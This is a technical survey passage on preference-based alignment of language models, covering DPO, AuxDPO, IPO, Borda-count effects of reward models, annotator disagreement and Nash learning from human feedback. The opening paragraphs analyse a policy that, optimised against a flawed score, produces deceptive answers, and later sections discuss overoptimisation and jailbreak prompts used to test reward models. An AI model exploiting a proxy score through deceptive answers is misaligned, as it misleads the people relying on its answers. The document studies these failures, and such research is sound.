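The policy with the best worst case multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor proportional to the score. It gives good answers 99.6% of the time and deceptive ones 0.4%, for a true reward of 0.96. The KL-regularised optimum uses a factor exponential in the score, and no choice of β brings its true reward above 0.77. This is because, with a small β, the exponential factor is enormously larger for an answer with a score of 2 than for one with a score of 1, while the proportional factor is only twice as large.

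For long answers, the χ² divergence grows as quickly as the coverage coefficient, so the guarantee may allow very little change to the policy. The developer also has to know the correlation between the score and the true reward, which rare answers can strongly affect. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no deceptive ones. In such a sample, the score and the true reward agree perfectly, so the measured correlation is 1. With ρ = 1, the formula reduces to Z, so the robust method maximises the score and gives the deceptive answer every time.

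## Do methods that skip the reward model keep its guarantees?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO; Rafailov et al., 2023) trains the policy on people's comparisons without fitting a reward model. The recorded choices act as fixed labels, so DPO keeps the optimisation guarantees of ordinary supervised learning. But it reaches the same policy as RLHF only under conditions that language models are unlikely to meet exactly, and lowering its loss doesn't always improve the answers.

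### How a policy can serve as its own reward model

The optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, π⋆, multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. DPO puts the policy under training, π, in place of π⋆ and minimises the usual reward-model loss. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same prompt, this is

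loss = −log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

The policy's implicit reward is β log(π/π₀). A small enough gradient step on one pair raises log π(w) relative to log π(l), although both may fall. As with a reward model, the step is larger when the implicit rewards predict the verdict badly. Backpropagation computes the whole step, so the model doesn't have to generate answers during training.

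Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer A to B, and the reference model produces each 50% of the time. The loss is lowest when the policy produces A 73% of the time if β = 1, and more than 99.99% of the time if β = 0.1. Fitting a reward model to the same preferences and then solving the KL-regularised objective exactly would give the same two policies.

The loss is also convex if the policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of each probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising term. The normalising term cancels when the log-probability of l is subtracted from that of w, which leaves logistic regression. For a full neural network, training is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point.

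With unlimited data and training that finds the lowest loss, DPO matches RLHF under three conditions:

- The policy class, meaning the set of policies that the network can represent, contains the KL-regularised optimum.
- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The comparisons cover the answers that matter and connect them, so that they determine the reward gaps.

### When the network cannot represent the optimum

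*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when only the first condition fails. Three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

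If β = 1, which fits the published results, the implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by θ. The true gap between them is 1, so comparisons of A with C pull θ towards 1. Comparisons of B with C pull it towards −2, and comparisons of A with B towards −½. No single value fits all three, so DPO fits a compromise that weights each pair in proportion to how often people compared it.

If people compare A with C 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times, the compromise is θ = 0.40. The policy then ranks A above B, although B is better, and its average reward is lower than before training. If they compare each pair 10 times, θ is −0.43 and the average reward rises.

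| Method | θ, uneven counts | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Average reward, equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.199 | 1.20 |

The calculation uses the exact preference probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss, so the failure is not due to a lack of data or a poor optimiser. A separate reward model with one score per answer would recover the gaps of 1 and 2 regardless of the counts. Optimising the policy against it could not lower the average reward, because the policy can always stay at the starting model, which has no KL penalty.

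Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, in KL divergence weighted by the number of comparisons. The weights matter only if the policy class can't express the true reward, in which case they can determine whether training helps or harms.

### How AuxDPO adds the missing freedom

AuxDPO, the proposed fix, adds an adjustable offset to each answer's implicit reward while fitting the verdicts. It constrains the offsets so that adding them to the true reward would not change the RLHF policy, at least for small moves away from the reference model. The offsets can therefore account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, while leaving the target value of θ unchanged.

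In the example, the constraint requires A and B to have the same offset, δ. Raising θ from zero makes A more likely and B less likely by the same amount, so an equal bonus for both does not change the best direction. We can set C's offset to zero. Fitting the true gaps then requires θ + δ = 1 and −θ + δ = 2, which gives δ = 1.5 and θ = −0.5, regardless of the counts.

AuxDPO's guarantee assumes β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. With β = 1, the exact RLHF optimum in this example is about θ = −1, with an average reward of 1.42. AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only about half as far.

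Gopalan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from the benchmark itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO used nearly three times as much memory as DPO on most of the graphics processors. The results show that AuxDPO can help, but not that misspecification caused DPO's lower accuracy, since two extra variables per comparison may help in other ways, such as by absorbing unusual verdicts.

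### Near-unanimous verdicts and IPO

If every rater prefers A to B, a larger reward gap always fits the data better, so no finite gap is best. DPO builds the gap into the policy, so in the limit the policy never produces B. This holds for every β, so a heavier KL penalty doesn't prevent it. If only 99% prefer A and the reference model produces both equally often, the best-fitting odds of A over B do depend on β. They are 99 to 1 with β = 1 and about 10²⁰ to 1 with β = 0.1.

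Unanimity is common because most pairs in a preference dataset have only one verdict. A policy with a separate parameter for every answer would fit each of these verdicts by reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero. The effect is less extreme in neural networks because they share parameters between answers and developers stop training early. A separate reward model has finite scores no matter when its training stops, and the developer can then choose a β to limit their effect on the policy.

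Azar et al. proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to keep the penalty effective. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

loss = ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) − 1 )²

If a share p of people prefer A, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is 2p − 1, so the gap for a single pair can't exceed 1, even if everyone agrees. With β = 1 and a starting policy that gives both answers equally often, a unanimous vote for A leads to a policy that gives A 73% of the time. If 73% of people prefer A, the policy gives A 61% of the time.

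IPO's result still depends on what the policy class can express. In the three-answer example, IPO lowers the average reward to 0.969 with uneven counts and raises it to 1.03 with equal counts. Both changes are smaller than DPO's, partly because IPO moves the policy less.

Even a fully flexible policy can't always match IPO's targets. If everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the target gap is 1 for all three pairs. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so all three gaps can't be 1.

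### Three sources of error in DPO

DPO has the same limitation, because in any method that gives each answer one score, the score gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far people's preferences are from satisfying this rule. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A sum to zero. The paper's measure, the triangle-curl, is the square of this sum, averaged over random triples of answers. It is zero only if the preferences fit the model.

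Preferences can fail this test without forming a cycle. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer A to C. The log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A add up to about 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but the test requires 0. Given the first two preferences, the Bradley–Terry model would require 88% to prefer A to C. The best-fitting scores preserve the order but predict 66%, 66% and 80% instead of 73% for each pair.

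Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss, meaning the gap between the trained model's loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. Their bound has three parts:

- **Structural error**, at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, remains however large the network or dataset.
- **Approximation error** reflects how well a network of a given size can represent the best scores. It shrinks as the network grows.
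- **Sampling error** comes from having finitely many comparisons. It depends on the number of verdicts and on how flexible the network is, so enlarging the network to reduce approximation error can make it worse.

If training stops above the lowest loss on the sample, the remaining difference in loss adds to the bound. A matching lower bound shows that a positive triangle-curl makes some error unavoidable, provided both the true and the predicted preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

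The bound is more useful for separating these causes than for planning. If the prompts and answers have 1,000 numerical features, making the network ten times wider lowers the approximation bound by less than 1%. The theory also defines the policy by reweighting the reference model with a score network's outputs. This involves the same intractable normalising constant that DPO was designed to avoid.

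Contextual preference accuracy measures how often training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. A low excess loss guarantees that this accuracy is close to the best possible, with a shortfall of at most √(2 × excess loss). In the 73% example, with all three answers equally common, the structural part of this bound allows a shortfall of 14 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero because the fitted order is right.

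Wills and colleagues point out that this accuracy doesn't show that the policy gives better answers. In the earlier example, readers approve of A, B and C 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and the model initially gives these answers 1%, 49% and 50% of the time. People compare only A with B. A new policy gives A and B 0.5% of the time each, and C 99% of the time. It has made A more likely relative to B, so its accuracy is as high as possible, but average approval has dropped from 30% to 11%.

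### Answers that nobody compared

DPO's loss allows such a policy because C does not appear in it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler case. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. If the reference model gives all three equally often, any policy that makes A and B equally likely minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives C 99.9% of the time. With β = 0.1, giving C that often corresponds to overrating it by only 0.76 points.

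Song et al. argued in 2024 that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the reference model must give a reasonable probability to every answer that any candidate policy might favour. Gopalan and colleagues add that global coverage is not sufficient. In their example, the reference model gives each of three answers a third of the time, and DPO still fails.

The loss also does not determine the absolute probabilities of the compared answers, a problem Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. If the preferred answer falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 20% to 1%, the loss decreases, even though 29 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers.

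A falling probability for preferred answers is not always a bad sign. Developers often start by training the reference model to imitate those answers, so almost any later change to the policy makes them less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that performance improved at first as these probabilities fell, and only later got worse.

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues measured overoptimisation in DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat ones written by people. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, this win rate generally rose and then fell, much as the gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with separate reward models. When the penalty was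 weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. These results show that removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimisation, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly it sets in today, because the models are old and small and GPT-4 stood in for human judges.

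Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards was strongly related to the win rate, so a developer could not have found its peak by watching the usual training statistics.

### Does RLHF or DPO have the smaller error?

Nika and colleagues compare the two methods for linear rewards and log-linear policies, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences and exact optimisation. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the shortfalls due to limited data are

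RLHF: √(d_R/n)

DPO: d_P/(βn)

where n is the number of comparisons, and d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. Both methods also lose some reward because the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

If both have 1,000 features and β is 0.1, the two expressions are equal at 100,000 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, RLHF's is 0.32 and DPO's is 1. With a million, RLHF's is 0.03 and DPO's is 0.01. So RLHF does better with little data, and DPO with a lot.

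This comparison holds β fixed. RLHF can use a very small β to reduce the error from the penalty, but in DPO a small β increases the error from limited data. The best compromise for DPO is a β proportional to √(d_P/n), which makes its error proportional to √(d_P/n) too. Which method has the smaller bound then depends on the number of features. This tends to favour RLHF, because the theorem for DPO requires policy features rich enough to express every reward in the class.

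DPO has an advantage if the true reward lies outside the linear class. RLHF's bound then includes the misspecification error that more data cannot remove, whereas DPO's corresponding term shrinks if β falls as the data grow. But this result assumes that the policy class contains the regularised optimum, an assumption that fails in the example where DPO lowers the average reward. Whether skipping the reward model helps therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy is harder to represent.

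### Which objectives raise the win rate?

A developer also needs to know whether progress during training leads to answers that people prefer. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, answer this using win rate, the probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed competitor's.

Some form of win rate is provably the only evaluation that meets two requirements. For a single pair of answers, the evaluation must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer, and it must weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. The first requirement still allows probabilities to be rescaled before averaging. Average reward under the Bradley–Terry model is one such rescaled win rate, up to a constant, so RLHF without the KL penalty optimises a win rate directly. If the reward model is right, any improvement in that objective raises the win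 rate. With the penalty, an improvement means a higher win rate, a smaller divergence from the reference model, or both.

DPO lacks this property. In the three-answer example with uneven counts, minimising the DPO loss lowers the win rate against the starting model from 50% to 48%. Using fresh answers from the current policy would not fully solve the problem, because the loss measures how well the policy predicts verdicts rather than how often its answers win. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to use win rate instead of loss to choose between saved versions of a DPO model.

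Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers also skips the reward model, but its potential gain is limited. If both answers in each pair come from the starting model, a perfect imitator of the winners has a win rate against that model of

½ + 2 × (variance of the answers' own win rates)

with the variance averaged over prompts. For the three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, this is 55.5%, whereas always giving B would win 70.4% of the time.

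In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, however, RLHF did much worse than its theory predicts. Zhang and Ranganath used a judge model both to label the data and to measure the win rate. On one dataset, RLHF with a learned reward won between 58% and 67% of comparisons with the starting model, depending on β. The win rate fell to between 44% and 54% when they replaced the learned reward with the judge's preference probabilities, a change that should have helped.

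Across all the win-rate optimisation variants they tried, lower training loss was associated with a higher win rate, while β, rescaling and the preference model had no significant effect. They conclude that the difficulty of optimising the objective limits RLHF more than the objective itself does. This evidence comes from one small model and one implementation of PPO, so a better optimiser might change the ranking. They suggest running RLHF with several random seeds because its results vary so much.

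## What is learned when people disagree or their preferences form a cycle?

When people disagree, reward-model training still converges, but the resulting ranking can depend on which pairs of answers they compared. If their combined preferences form a cycle, no ranking fits them. For this case, researchers have used methods that treat training as a game between two policies.

### Reward models rank answers by Borda count

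Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of being preferred to another answer. Here it is 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count if it has a separate score for each answer and is trained on unlimited data in which all pairs are compared equally often. Such a model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B.

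*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what voting theory implies for RLHF, gives a short proof that the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate. At the minimum of the loss, its slope in each answer's score is zero. This happens only when the average win rate that the model predicts for the answer equals the actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores and the Borda counts have the same order.

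In the example, the fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives B 95% of the time. If people had compared only A and B, A's fitted score would be 0.41 higher than B's, and the policy would give A 98% of the time.

How often C appears also matters. If each answer in a pair is drawn independently, and A and B are equally likely, B comes first only if C makes up more than 20% of the draws. Paraphrases can also change which answer comes first. With four versions of A, one of B and one of C, all equally likely, C makes up one in six draws and A comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia et al. that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. The result depends on how similarity between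 answers is measured.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO, whose implicit rewards rank options in the same order as Borda count. The paper also estimates how much different groups liked each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often options were compared could change the Borda ranking on 306 of these questions and the top choice on 136. More data would not fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

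B may be a reasonable choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Some people would favour B as the compromise, and others would favour A as the majority's choice. But it is hard to defend a procedure that switches between them depending on how often the data includes an answer that nobody ranks first.

### Other consequences of a hidden vote

Fitting the reward model amounts to an election, so annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A falsely report that they rank C above B, the Borda counts become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A wins.

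Data cleaning can also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the verdicts on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Fitting to these majority choices ranks answers by how many pairwise comparisons they win, so A would come first in the example.

The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, which isn't true when answers share parameters. Ge et al. proved that a linear reward model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons.

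### Majorities and strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose one point of reward when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain ten. Mentioning the grant raises average reward by 1.2 points, but 80% of judgements favour leaving it out.

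No algorithm can correct this from the verdicts alone. If the poorer students gained only two points each, mentioning the grant would lower the average reward by 0.4, but every verdict would be the same. This example assumes people always choose what they prefer, but Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are also insufficient when people choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

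If people's deviations from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks answers by average reward. This assumption is plausible for careless mistakes but not for the grant, which one group feels much more strongly about than the other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, including who made the judgement and what instructions they had. Their main test used a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then tested the reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs,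 compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness judgements and 25.1% for one trained on both.

One proposal is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data, 77% for harmlessness data and 53% for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden disagreement. In another version, ranking answers by a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of the distribution, cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. These results concern only reward models, and no chatbots were trained on them.

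### Which aggregate is a valid target?

Shirali and colleagues divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and ask how to combine the rewards into one target. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards must not change how a valid target ranks answers.

Judging answers by the worst-off group fails this test because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which answer wins. Suppose answer Y gives two groups rewards of 1 and 5, and answer Z gives them 2 and 3. The lower reward is 1 for Y and 2 for Z, so Z wins. Adding 10 to all the first group's rewards makes the lower reward 5 for Y and 3 for Z, so Y wins. The average favours Y both times.

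Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) pass. The proof covers only rules that score an answer by combining the groups' rewards for that answer, so it doesn't apply to Borda count, which also depends on the alternatives. They favour weighting everyone equally, but acknowledge that this is a social choice. There is also a hidden assumption about scale, because the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a person's rewards from how consistently they choose. Someone who cares deeply but answers carelessly therefore counts for less.

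### What annotator information makes possible

Suppose two equally large groups compare A and B. The reward gap between A and B is 3 for the first group and −1 for the second, so the average gap is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 95% of the first group's verdicts and 27% of the second's favour A. When the verdicts are pooled, 61% favour A, so a reward model or DPO would learn a gap of 0.45 instead of 1.

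Knowing which verdicts came from the same person helps improve on this. If half of all verdicts favour A, everyone may be undecided, or people may be split into two firm camps. An undecided person gives the same verdict twice only half the time, whereas a member of a firm camp nearly always does. Pairs of verdicts from the same person therefore show how much people differ, and Shirali and colleagues use them to correct the DPO loss. The correction is approximate. In the example, the actual share of verdicts is 61%, while the share predicted from the true average gap is 73% without the correction and 55% with it.

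A loss is consistent if minimising it leads to the right policy as the data grow. Shirali and colleagues find a consistent loss for data in which every type gives a verdict on every pair. The loss uses only the unanimous verdicts. In the example, both groups choose A with probability 0.256 and both choose B with probability 0.035. The ratio of these probabilities is e². The exponent is the sum of the two groups' gaps, so halving the exponent gives the correct average gap of 1. But the groups disagree 71% of the time, and the loss discards those cases.

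They prove that, with more than three types, every consistent loss must also ignore split verdicts if it depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. A simplified case shows why. If both groups had a gap of 1, the average would be unchanged and so would the ratio between the two unanimous outcomes. But the chance that the first group chooses A and the second B, relative to both choosing B, would fall from e³ to e. If such split verdicts influenced the policy, the strength of their influence would differ between these two populations, even though training should lead to the same policy in both. The only way to avoid this in every population is to ignore split verdicts.

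Training a separate reward model for each type of annotator and averaging the scores would use all the data, but it would take more training and storage and require knowing each annotator's type.

Shirali and colleagues tested the consistent loss on an 8-billion-parameter model, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. But they drew new verdicts on each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out most of the effect of discarding data.

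### When no answer beats all the others

Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each person's preferences are consistent, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted equally to all three pairs gives every answer the same score. If the groups instead make up 34%, 33% and 33% of people, A gets a slightly higher score than the others. A policy that maximises the score then always gives A, although 66% of people prefer C to A.

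The alternative is a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy that produces an answer, and a player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that player's answer. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Because the game is symmetric, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. It is called a minimax policy because it has the best possible worst-case win rate. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists when the number of answers is finite, though it may have to choose among answers at random.

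With three equal groups, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. If the groups are instead 34%, 33% and 33% of the population, it gives A 34%, B 32% and C 34% of the time, so a small change in the population changes the policy only slightly. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the example with groups of 60% and 40%, that answer is A, whether or not anybody is asked about C.

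Voting theorists have studied this solution since the 1960s under the name "maximal lottery". Paul Christiano suggested it for training AI systems in an early Arbital post, *Optimizing with comparisons*. He proposed sampling two outputs from the current model, comparing them, and following the gradient with respect to the first output only. He wrote that such systems will reach the minimax equilibrium "if they converge", but the simplest updates do not converge when preferences form a cycle.

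### Why simple updates circle

One simple update, a form of online mirror descent, multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the current policy) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here η is the step size.

In the cycle with three equal groups, suppose the policy starts with A at 50% and B and C at 25% each. C's share grows because C beats A. Once C is common, B starts to gain because it beats C, and once B is common, A gains again.

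With very small steps, the product of the three probabilities stays constant, so the policy never gets closer to the equilibrium, where this product is largest. Each answer's probability keeps cycling between 19% and 50%. Larger steps move the policy away from the equilibrium, because each one reduces the product. With η = 6, for example, A starts at 50%, C reaches 61% after 4 steps, B reaches 76% after 9 and A reaches 87% after 14.

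With very small steps, π(A), π(B) and π(C) each average exactly one third over a full circle. This is because log(π(A)/π(B)) changes at a rate proportional to 1 − 3π(C) and returns to its starting value after a full circle, so π(C) must average one third. The same argument applies to A and B.

In average-iterate convergence, the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, whereas in last-iterate convergence, the current policy does. For suitable step sizes, the general theory guarantees that the average policy's shortfall is at most a constant divided by √T after T steps. But to use the average policy, a developer would have to store every past model and choose one at random for each reply, which is impractical for large language models. Averaging the models' parameters does not produce the same policy.

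### Nash learning from human feedback

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model to predict the chance that a person prefers one answer to another. Unlike a reward model, it can represent preferences that form a cycle. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions don't depend on how often people compared each pair, but with limited data they can.

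They then subtract the usual KL penalty, with weight β, from each player's payoff and look for the equilibrium of the resulting game. This equilibrium is unique, but it generally differs from that of the original game.

The penalty helps because it pulls the policy inwards while the cycle pushes it around. Close to the equilibrium of the three-answer cycle, with a reference model that gives all three equally often, a step of size η multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about

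√((1 − ηβ)² + η²/108)

With a step size of η = 1 and no penalty, the distance grows by 0.5% per step. A penalty of β = 0.1 makes it shrink by about 9% per step, but with β = 0.001 it still grows. With a penalty that light, the distance shrinks only if the steps are smaller.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, also changes the opponent. The policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference model, and the mixture becomes the starting point for the next update. They prove that after T steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most

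8 / (β²(T + 1))

With β = 0.1, getting this bound down to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. The theorem assumes exact win rates and a tabular policy.

Munos and colleagues also trained neural networks to summarise text and used the language model PaLM 2 Large to judge the summaries. It preferred the best Nash-MD model's summaries to those of an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison is not a fair test of which method is better, because the two relied on different learned models.

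### Looking ahead before each step

Extragradient methods use a trial step to counteract the circling. The algorithm takes an ordinary step, measures every answer's win rate against the resulting trial policy, then uses these win rates to take the real step from the original policy. Near the equilibrium of the cycle, with η = 1 and no penalty, this shrinks the policy's distance to it by about 0.5% per step, whereas the plain update increases the distance by the same amount.

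Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) prove in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that, with exact win rates and a KL penalty, each step multiplies the divergence from equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ. In the long run, this is much faster than a rate of 1/T. If the win rates are noisy, the bound holds for the expected divergence, with an added fixed term proportional to the variance of the noise. With a small β, the method can also bring the final policy within ε of equilibrium in the original game, without the penalty. For a fixed set of answers, this takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, ignoring logarithms.

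The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible answers. With β = 0.1, a tenfold improvement takes about 160 steps for three answers and about 46 million for a million answers. A language model can give far more than a million replies. The theory covers tabular policies, and the version for neural networks also requires comparing answers drawn uniformly from all possible answers. Since most of these would be gibberish, Zhou and colleagues approximated this by making the model's own sampling more random.

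In an experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, EGPO's best version beat the reference model 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD. These win rates came from the same preference model that supplied the training signal.

### Staying close to the previous policy

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study policies whose answers share parameters. They first analyse plain self-play with policy gradients, in which a model competes against its current self. The final policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game if the gradients satisfy an approximate version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition and β is large enough. The lower limit on β arises because the opponent, and therefore the best reply to it, changes at every step. They don't know whether the limit is needed outside the proof, but progress was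 unsteady in their experiments with small β.

The proximal point method removes the lower limit on β. In each round, it adds a second KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's final policy, then uses self-play to approximately solve the resulting game. The original penalty stays in place throughout, so the target is still the equilibrium for the original β.

A heavier second penalty makes each round easier to solve but reduces the progress per round. If the two penalties have equal weight, the bound on the divergence from equilibrium shrinks by a third per round, apart from an error caused by solving the rounds inexactly. If the second penalty is ten times as heavy as the first, the bound shrinks by about 5% per round.

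For tabular policies and a single prompt, getting within ε of equilibrium takes on the order of 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With many prompts and a suitable shared parameterisation, the counts become 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons, so halving ε can take 16 times as many comparisons. If the PL condition holds only approximately, an additional error remains. Checking even the approximate condition for a large language model is as hard as it was for fixed labels.

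| Method | What approaches equilibrium | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent, as described by Munos and colleagues | Average of all policies | Shortfall of order 1/√T | Convex problem in the space of policies |
| Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues | Final policy, penalised game | KL divergence of order 1/(β²T) | Tabular policy, exact win rates |
| EGPO, Zhou and colleagues | Final policy, penalised game | Divergence shrinks like (1 − ηβ)^T, plus a noise term | Tabular softmax, step size below about 1/(2N) |
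| Self-play policy gradient, Tiapkin and colleagues | Final policy, penalised game | Within ε after about 1/ε to 1/ε² updates | Approximate PL condition, large enough β |
| Proximal point, Tiapkin and colleagues | Final policy, penalised game | Same order as self-play | Approximate PL condition, no lower limit on β |

The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the separate rounds with an anchor that slowly follows the model. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, a separate, larger judge model preferred Nash Prox's answers to those of online IPO 56.3% of the time and to those of online DPO 53.4% of the time. Both online methods train on fresh answers from the current model. The test shows a modest advantage in one setting, but it does not test the convergence theorem.

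### How errors in the preference model affect the equilibrium

A developer has to estimate people's preferences from a limited number of comparisons, so even perfect optimisation finds the equilibrium of a game that differs slightly from the one defined by their actual preferences. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the resulting loss for a preference model that can represent cycles. In this model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on a matrix that describes how the features of one answer interact with those of the other.

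With a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the average squared error in the estimated preferences, measured on the features of that policy's own answers. Reducing the error tenfold therefore reduces the bound a hundredfold. Without a penalty, the bound shrinks only in proportion to the error. Lee and colleagues prove that the bound also depends on the squared error for any other strongly convex penalty. The constant in the bound grows as the penalty gets lighter. Their guarantees for learning from sampled comparisons also require the available answers to vary enough in every feature, which is another form of coverage.

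### Is the equilibrium what anyone wants?

In the three-answer cycle, the equilibrium policy chooses its answer at random, though nobody asked for that. Two people with the same question may get different answers, and whichever answer the policy gives, two-thirds of people would have preferred one particular alternative. When there is a majority winner, the policy always gives that answer, whatever the minority prefers. In the Pell Grant example, it never mentions the grant, however much poorer students would benefit.

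Christiano finds it hard to rate an answer in isolation, because a fair rating depends on the alternatives, and much easier to compare two answers. He argues that if comparisons are all we have, the minimax equilibrium is the only solution that could be sensible, though he grants that this doesn't make it sensible.

Christiano then argues that no replacement is reliably better than an answer in the equilibrium. For any proposed replacement, the original does better against some plausible third answer. In the cycle, C beats A, but A does better than C against B. He is satisfied with this for most of the uses he has in mind, even if the comparisons don't show how strong a preference is.

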